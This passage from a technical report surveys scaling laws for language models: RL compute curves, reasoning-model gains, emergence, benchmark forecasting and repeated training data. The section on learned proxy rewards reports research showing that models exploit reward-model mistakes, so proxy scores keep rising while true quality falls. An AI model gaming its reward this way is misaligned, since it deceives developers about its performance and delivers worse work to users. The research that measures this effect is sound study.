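(11,272/10,000)^1.89 = 1.254, so R = 0.30 + 0.345/2.254 = 0.453

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, short answers | Pass rate, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours. If both started from 0.40, they would cross at about 28,000.

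The compute-equivalent gain from longer answers depends on the target pass rate, so a single figure cannot describe this difference. To reach a pass rate of 0.60, the long-answer recipe needs about 31,000 GPU-hours and the short-answer recipe about 15,000, so the gain is roughly 0.5, meaning that longer answers take about twice the compute. Only the long-answer recipe reaches 0.62, so the gain at that pass rate is infinite.

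### How well early curves predict later ones

Developers can avoid choosing the wrong recipe if they can predict a run's ceiling from its early results. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of their 16,000-GPU-hour runs, and the curves closely predicted the later measurements. In their largest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a pass rate ceiling of 0.645, and the measured rate leveled off near 0.65 by 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted a ceiling of 1.0.

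These forecasts mostly cover a doubling of compute, a much easier test than the Marin group's 300-fold extrapolation of pre-training loss. They also apply to new problems of the same kind as those in training.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sigmoid with a simpler log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Both formulas were fitted to the first 200 steps of two runs, which then continued to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps the formulas were often almost indistinguishable, because the middle of a sigmoid is close to a straight line. After that, the run trained only on math problems stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run trained on math and code leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. Both formulas predicted math scores well but were less reliable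 for coding and planning.

It is therefore hard to tell where a run's ceiling is while the run is still climbing steadily. Cheng, Huang and colleagues note that Meta reported log-linear gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model, which is consistent with either a distant ceiling or no ceiling.

### How pre-training affects the reward curve

The sigmoid takes the pre-trained model as given. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both stages, using chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pre-trained models on human games and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two stages. Their formula joins pre-training loss to reward:

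R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pre-training loss, T is the number of pre-training tokens, C_RL is the reinforcement learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the pass rate when C_RL equals C_ref, and g gives the increase in pass rate for each tenfold increase in C_RL.

Models with a lower pre-training loss reached higher pass rates, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the reference amount. Models that had seen more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning, so pre-training increases how much models gain from reinforcement learning as well as raising their starting point. In the fitted law, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as total compute grew and the best model size rose from 50 million to 680 million parameters.

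Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on math, at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. However, the percentages come from small chess models, and the straight-line form applies only while scores are well below their ceiling.

### When the reward is a learned proxy

A program can check a chess move or a numerical answer. For tasks such as summarizing a text, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

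Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for large numbers of human ratings. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these judgments to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

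The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, quality peaks at d = 4.5 and is back at its starting level by d = 12.2. Since d grows throughout training, more compute beyond the peak lowers true quality.

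The formula was different for best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one:

R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models gave a higher peak gold score. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not improve the best gold score at a given distance and worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment leaves out the inconsistency of real human judges.

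*Direct alignment* methods learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but they are still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should let the model move for a given number of human comparisons, since the peak's position depends on that number.

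### Environments and graders as inputs

In reinforcement learning, a set of environments takes the place of a text collection. Each environment consists of a task, a setting where the model can act, and a grader that scores the outcome. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments.

The value of an environment depends on the model that trains in it. In a common family of methods, the model learns from the difference between each answer's reward and the average reward for the same problem. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, that difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 answers per problem and a success rate of 50%, the answers almost always include both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1% this happens only 15% of the time, and at 0.1% only 1.6% of the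 time. Sampling 512 answers at the 0.1% success rate raises the chance to 40%, but takes 32 times as much compute for sampling.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide the budget in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They write it as

C = B_p·n·M

where B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of answers per problem and M is the number of updates. The best n rose with the budget and then leveled off. On easier problems, more answers made the model's successes more consistent, but 2,048 per problem did no better than 512. On hard problems, a larger n mattered because it turned up rare correct answers. Khatri and colleagues had seen almost no effect from changing n, but they tried only 8 to 32 answers at a fixed total batch size.

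Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue that the benefit of increasing n must level off when the starting model and the set of problems are fixed, much as a larger network stops helping without more data. Problems also become less useful for training as the model improves. The ScaleRL recipe permanently drops any problem the model solves at least 90% of the time. Developers therefore need a supply of harder problems to keep training productive.

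Training a model on new problems in one subject does not reliably improve its performance in others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 math problems. Both improved at math, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding but did not improve its performance on every other task.

Graders can use a noticeable share of the compute. Checking the final answer takes little compute, but it gives only one score for a response that may be thousands of tokens long. A learned grader can also score the intermediate steps, but this requires running another model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the compute used for grading as part of the training budget and treats reward quality as something a developer can scale, alongside model size and the number of responses.

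### The gain from reasoning training

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates o1's compute-equivalent gain over an ordinary model. They fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then divided the compute at which the curve matches o1's score by the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point.

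On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the gain was about 9. Across three science and math benchmarks and several pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

The factor of 10 includes the benefit of thinking longer when answering. For Anthropic's models, Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Since gains multiply, each would contribute a factor of about 3. They had to guess which model each reasoning model was built on, and they did not separate out other improvements made in the meantime. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were largest in areas such as math, where answers are easy to check.

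The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that further gains of this kind will require far more compute. He read the slopes off charts that OpenAI had published for o1. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score on AIME, a math competition, from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in compute at answer time raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the reinforcement learning rate, the second gain would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3, the successor to o1, showed a similar slope.

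Ord's argument depends on reinforcement learning having started with little compute relative to pre-training. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training budget, or by 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that budget, a factor of 5.5. The early gains, which required little additional total compute, are consistent with Ho and Berg's large estimate, but they cannot continue with such small increases in the total.

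The arithmetic is sound, but the slope is less certain because it comes from one company's models on a test with a maximum score. On an S-curve, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute depends on the starting point. Both Khatri et al. and Shen et al. also found that a larger or better pre-trained model gains more from the same reinforcement learning compute. Ord also estimates that matching the jump between two generations of GPT models would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. This estimate combines the slope with two other rough conversions, and Ord calls it an educated guess.

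Outsiders cannot easily check such estimates because the leading laboratories publish little about this stage. OpenAI removed the compute figures from its o1 charts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a partial exception. It used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. xAI showed a chart in July 2025 suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page attributes to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. These figures are too few to establish a trend in post-training compute, as Epoch AI's essay acknowledges, so estimates of overall software progress do not fully capture improvements in post-training.

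## From loss to performance on tasks

As loss falls steadily, performance can improve suddenly on one task, gradually on another and not at all on a third. The way tests turn a model's predictions into scores partly explains these differences.

### How scoring shapes the curve

Suppose a math problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it solves the problem with probability p^10. The loss column below treats each step as a single token.

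| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Ten-step problems solved | Fifty-step problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 61% |

Between the first row and the third, the loss falls by only 0.17, but the success rate on ten-step problems rises from 11% to 60%. On fifty-step problems, most of the gain comes after accuracy per step passes 0.95. Real steps are not independent, since a model can misread the problem at the start or notice a mistake and fix it, but small changes in reliability per step still lead to larger changes in success on long answers.

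Multiple-choice tests distort progress in another way. The usual scoring method counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct option from 0.02 to 0.04 and that of a wrong option from 0.01 to 0.05. The loss on the correct option falls by 0.69, but the model's score on the question drops from 1 to 0.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When they divided the probability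 of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the share further. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers, which pre-training scaling laws do not cover.

### The dispute over emergence

In 2022, researchers had a growing list of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones did well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2e22 FLOP of training compute and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the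 same at about 1e23 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 1e22 FLOP or less scored at about chance, while models trained with 3e23 to 5e23 FLOP did far better.

One of their examples was a prediction of failure that proved wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and was trained with 2.5e24 FLOP, later succeeded at the task.

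Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring method caused the jumps. On six of the emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. It was also not possible to tell from the loss at what scale the jump would come.

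Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring explains most of the effect. If the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, the chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right is about

Accuracy = exp(−n·(N/c)^α)

where c and α are constants and α is negative. This is the ten-step calculation again, with (N/c)^α as the loss per token. They tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted the number of wrong digits instead of requiring an exact answer, the sudden improvement became gradual. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. A test with 100 problems would usually have missed this, since it cannot distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

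"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. LaMDA's jumps in performance disappeared when the paper replaced one of these rules with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) then found jumps that remained when they changed the scoring method. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets throughout training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores rose from the start. Scores on the other four, which were MMLU, the Chinese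 exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the math test GSM8K, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score also began to improve at that threshold. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and tokenizer.

Both sides are partly right. All-or-nothing scoring explains the jumps in arithmetic but not the flat stretch on the exam benchmarks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also accepts that scoring can create false jumps, but reports discontinuous changes of its own. Forecasters need some signal from small models of how larger ones will perform, and Wei and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the loss on the correct answer often provides one.

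### Forecasting in two steps

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's researchers used that signal to forecast the accuracy of their largest Llama 3 model. They first fitted a line relating training compute to the log-probability of the correct answer, using models trained with up to 1e22 FLOP. They then fitted a sigmoid relating that log-probability to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to cover higher scores. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, used 3.8e25 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times as much as the largest run in the first step. They show the result for only one benchmark, ARC Challenge, where the forecast was only slightly too low.

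Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on more tasks. The first step fits the Chinchilla formula to the loss on a task's correct answers, L_task, instead of the loss on general text. The second step converts this loss into accuracy:

Accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k·(L_task − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the room for improvement above it, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve and k sets the steepness. For example, on a four-option test with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.6, the effect of a 0.1 fall in loss depends on where it starts. A fall from 1.0 to 0.9 raises accuracy by 3 points, from 28% to 31%. The same fall adds 14 points when it starts at 0.6, and less than 2 points when it starts at 0.2.

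Bhagia and colleagues fitted these formulas to 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training them took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the target models' actual scores on four of eight tasks, including MMLU. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

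Most of the error came from the first step. On ARC Challenge, the predicted loss was too high, and the accuracy forecast for the smaller target was off by 17% of the true value. Using the loss on ordinary web text as the intermediate measure cut that error to 1.4% but made the MMLU forecast for the larger target worse, so a forecaster would have to know in advance which measure suits which task. Errors tended to be larger on tasks whose loss fluctuated more near the end of a small model's training, so these fluctuations give some warning that a forecast may be poor.

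They also chose the test format carefully, having the small models score each option by the probability of its full text. When a test asks for the letter of the correct option instead, models show no ability until they have several billion parameters. Some of the flat stretch on MMLU may therefore occur because models haven't yet learned to answer with letters. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start in the experiments by Du and colleagues.

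### How many tasks are predictable

Bhagia and colleagues left out two tasks because their results were too noisy. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at a broader set of tasks, the 46 in an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was very noisy or improved suddenly.

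The pattern for a given task could also change between studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another, partly because the studies offered different numbers of answer choices. Comparisons between models also depended on the text used to measure loss. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than models trained on C4 when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code. They note that their data come from only two projects and that better measurement might solve some of these problems.

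Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, gave a more optimistic answer. They ran 130 training experiments with up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted accuracy directly to training compute without using loss:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and C is training compute. The curve has the same shape as the one for answers with many tokens. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.6, Q rises from 5% to 17%, 34%, 52%, 68% and then 79%.

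On 12 popular benchmarks, this formula predicted the accuracy of larger models with an average error of about 2% of the true value. Two-step forecasts on the same data had errors of 6% to 7%, even though they often fitted the smaller models better, because errors from the first step carried over into the second. Bhagia and colleagues had found that predicting accuracy in a single step was less accurate than using two, with errors above 30 points. But the tests were very different. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 6.7 in compute and kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Bhagia and colleagues made predictions for models trained with roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as their largest small run.

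The disagreement with Lourie and colleagues is partly about what counts as predictable. They count S-shaped breakthroughs as failures because such curves are hard to extrapolate, while the formula of Krajewski and colleagues is itself S-shaped. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to results at least 5 points above chance, and they limit their claim to a fixed mix of training data and to scales above a threshold that differs between tasks. Models trained only on C4 scaled normally on general questions but stayed near chance on code and math. Forecasters can use the formula once a model has begun to improve at a task, but they can't use it to predict when a model still at chance will start to improve.

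*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task performance as a challenge. It replaces the fixed formula with a learned predictor because different tasks follow curves of different shapes.

### Equal loss, different training data

The reversal between RedPajama and C4 raises the question of which choices in training change the relationship between loss and tasks. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated this with more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They compared each model's loss on general text, L_text, with its loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions, L_task, and found that both followed a shifted power law:

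L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

E_text and E_task are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. In experiments that changed one training choice at a time, the training data moved the curve substantially, the tokenizer had a minor effect, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or none. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, barely moved the curve.

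A better architecture mostly moves a model further along the same curve relating loss to task performance, so its benefit for tasks shows up in the loss. Better data can change the curve itself, so two models with equal loss on general text may perform differently on tasks. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from loss alone should therefore capture an improvement in architecture fairly well but may misjudge an improvement in data.

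Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with only about 420 million parameters, though they also used larger public models. Their result covers the loss on correct answers and does not extend to accuracy. One Mamba model followed the curve closely on ARC Challenge, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

### Measuring capability without loss

Most developers do not publish their models' losses, and losses measured on different text are not comparable, so forecasters have built capability measures from benchmark results alone.

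Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that account for most of the variation. The first combined score, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the differences between models. Three together explained about 97%. Within a family f, each capability score S rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

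S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families because some turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. A logistic curve, which Ruan and colleagues assume is the same for every family, then converts S into performance on a harder task. Under that assumption, they used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions. Their method can forecast how existing families will perform on a new task, but predicting a new family's performance from its compute requires that family's θ_f and ν_f.

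The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces capability to one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method from item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who took different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all three sets of numbers together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks.

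The numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 show how the same increase in ECI can have different effects:

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Ten points multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

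The method makes no assumption about compute or release dates, so forecasters can use it to estimate rates of improvement. It does assume that one number describes a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

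METR's time horizon replaces estimated difficulty with the time that people need. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the agents' success rates:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−s·(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, s is the slope and H is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With H = 60 minutes and s = 0.7, the agent would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The measure has an intuitive unit, but it assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends mainly on how long it takes a person. According to Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

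Whitfill and colleagues also checked how the horizon depends on training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and one slope fitted both families fairly well. The trend flattened at high compute, but less so after they corrected for models trained far from the best ratio of data to parameters. They estimated many horizons from benchmark scores, so this is modest evidence for a power law.

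### Compute, tools and software at answer time

A model's performance also depends on what happens after training. The simplest way to use more compute then is to try each problem many times. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt and some check can identify a correct answer, ten attempts solve 40% of the problems and a hundred solve 99%. In practice, problems differ in difficulty. If the same 5% average comes from a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, ten attempts solve 33% and no number of attempts solves more than 50%.

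Krajewski and colleagues measured this on coding problems and extended their formula to k attempts:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α·ln C + β·ln k + δ·ln C·ln k

Q is now the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute, and this benefit was larger for models trained with more compute. The formula predicted results for larger models and more attempts with an average error of 8%. Because one correct attempt is enough for a problem to count as solved, the formula applies only where tests or some other check can identify that attempt.

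Longer reasoning also works better in stronger models. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its steps beat ordinary prompting on math word problems only for models trained with more than about 1e23 FLOP. On eight-digit addition, writing out steps helped models trained with as little as about 9e19 FLOP, although those models had been trained in the technique. Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict the gains that larger models would get from writing out steps and from taking the most common of several answers. Models gain far more from the compute used for longer reasoning when they are trained to reason at length, as o1 and later models showed.

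Each problem requires its own answer-time compute. A model with 72 billion parameters uses about 1.4e15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. Making a hundred attempts of that length at each of four million problems would take as much compute as training Chinchilla.

Tools raise performance by taking over steps that the model does unreliably. If five of the ten steps in a problem are arithmetic and a calculator always gets them right, a model with 90% accuracy per step solves 59% of problems instead of 35%. Agent software, often called a scaffold, runs the model in a loop, passing its commands to a computer and returning the results so that the model can try again. If the software detects half of all wrong steps and gives the model one more try at each, accuracy per step rises from 90% to 94.5%, and the success rate on ten-step problems rises from 35% to 57%. Detecting every wrong step would raise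 the success rate to 90%.

A benchmark score thus describes a model together with its software and its compute budget. Ho and colleagues note that the outside results in their dataset generally did not use the same scaffold for every model, so some of the differences in the ECI may come from software. Further training on instructions or preferences can also change scores a great deal without changing pre-training compute. Because of this variation, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best attainable performance at each level of compute instead of the average.

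### From benchmarks to real work

A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Ho and colleagues tested how well different scores predicted METR's time horizon. Their combined capability score explained 85% of the variation among models held out of the fit. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizon less accurately than guessing the average for every model would have. A broad index is therefore better evidence of general progress than any single test, although the comparison involved few models and both measures are based on artificial tasks.

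Preparing a model for a test can also raise its score by more than it improves the underlying skill. Meta's researchers added the training problems of GSM8K and of MATH, another math benchmark, near the end of pre-training. This raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's scores by 24% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing. The researchers concluded that the large model did not need practice on that kind of problem. For a small model, the same score could reflect either broad mathematical skill or a little targeted practice.

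Even when an agent gets better at a task, its success rate overstates the work it saves if people must check the results. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, an agent succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes 15 minutes. If the person catches every failure and redoes the job, the average time is 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, a saving of a quarter. At a success rate of 80%, the average falls to 27 minutes.

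The saving also applies only to the part of a project the agent can do. If coding takes 40% of the time on a software project and the rest goes to deciding what to build and coordinating with other people, an agent that did all the coding instantly would make the project at most 1.67 times as fast.

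## What more data and better data contribute

Datasets with the same number of training tokens can differ in how many of those tokens are distinct, how good the text is, and how closely it resembles benchmark tasks. The formula for pre-training loss includes only the total number of tokens, D, but all three differences affect benchmark scores.

### Training on the same text more than once

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times as much compute calls for about twice as many tokens, so developers increasingly train for more than one epoch (a full pass through the dataset).

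To find out what a repeated token is worth, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective data D′:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one) and R\* is a fitted constant, about 15. Each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before, and the formula adds up these shrinking values. However long training lasts, D′ cannot exceed 16 times the number of distinct tokens.

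| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of distinct tokens | Value of the last pass, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| 100 | 16.0 | 0.1% |

These experiments are the source of a common rule of thumb that four epochs are almost as good as fresh data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters had a loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. But by the refitted Chinchilla formula, whose constants come from different text, about 150 billion fresh tokens would have been enough to match the loss after four epochs. By this estimate, the 134 billion repeated tokens were equivalent to about 106 billion fresh ones, or 79% of their number.

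In the 2023 formula, extra epochs can stop helping but can't make a model worse. But real models eventually overfit, meaning they memorize their training text and get worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but, as Kim and colleagues point out, left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting instead:

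L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1+R))^β + P·R·N/U

Repeated tokens now count in full in the data term, but the last term, with its fitted constant P, adds a penalty that raises the loss. The penalty grows with each repetition and with the number of parameters per distinct token, so repetition raises the loss more for larger models. This formula fitted better than the 2023 one, even on the data that Muennighoff and colleagues had published.

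The two approaches give different optimal model sizes and training lengths. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the 2023 formula gives a best model of 950 million parameters, trained for 7 epochs. A more detailed version of the penalty formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one's loss was about 0.09 lower. At half the compute, the loss gap between the two formulas' best models was only 0.01.

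Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided the choice of formula by reading the value of repeated tokens directly off the loss curves of models trained for one epoch. A token in its second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half at about

2.7·(D/N)^0.24 epochs

where D includes the repeats. That is 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The 2023 formula puts the same point at about 25 epochs. The models on this grid had at most 361 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for large ones.

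They also found that, with the number of distinct tokens fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the dataset grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. Repeating each part of the dataset several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats out, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (the loss in base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text in bytes).

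### Making up for scarce text with compute

The damage from repeating data depends on the training method. Weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting, pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each update. When Lovelace and colleagues made weight decay ten times as strong as usual, the penalty constant fell by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After they tuned the settings and raised weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value, the loss kept falling as models grew, approaching a limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of many separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.27. They estimated that the standard method, even with infinite compute, would need 5.17 times as much data to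 match an ensemble that also used larger models. A single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit, so most of the extra compute is needed for training rather than use.

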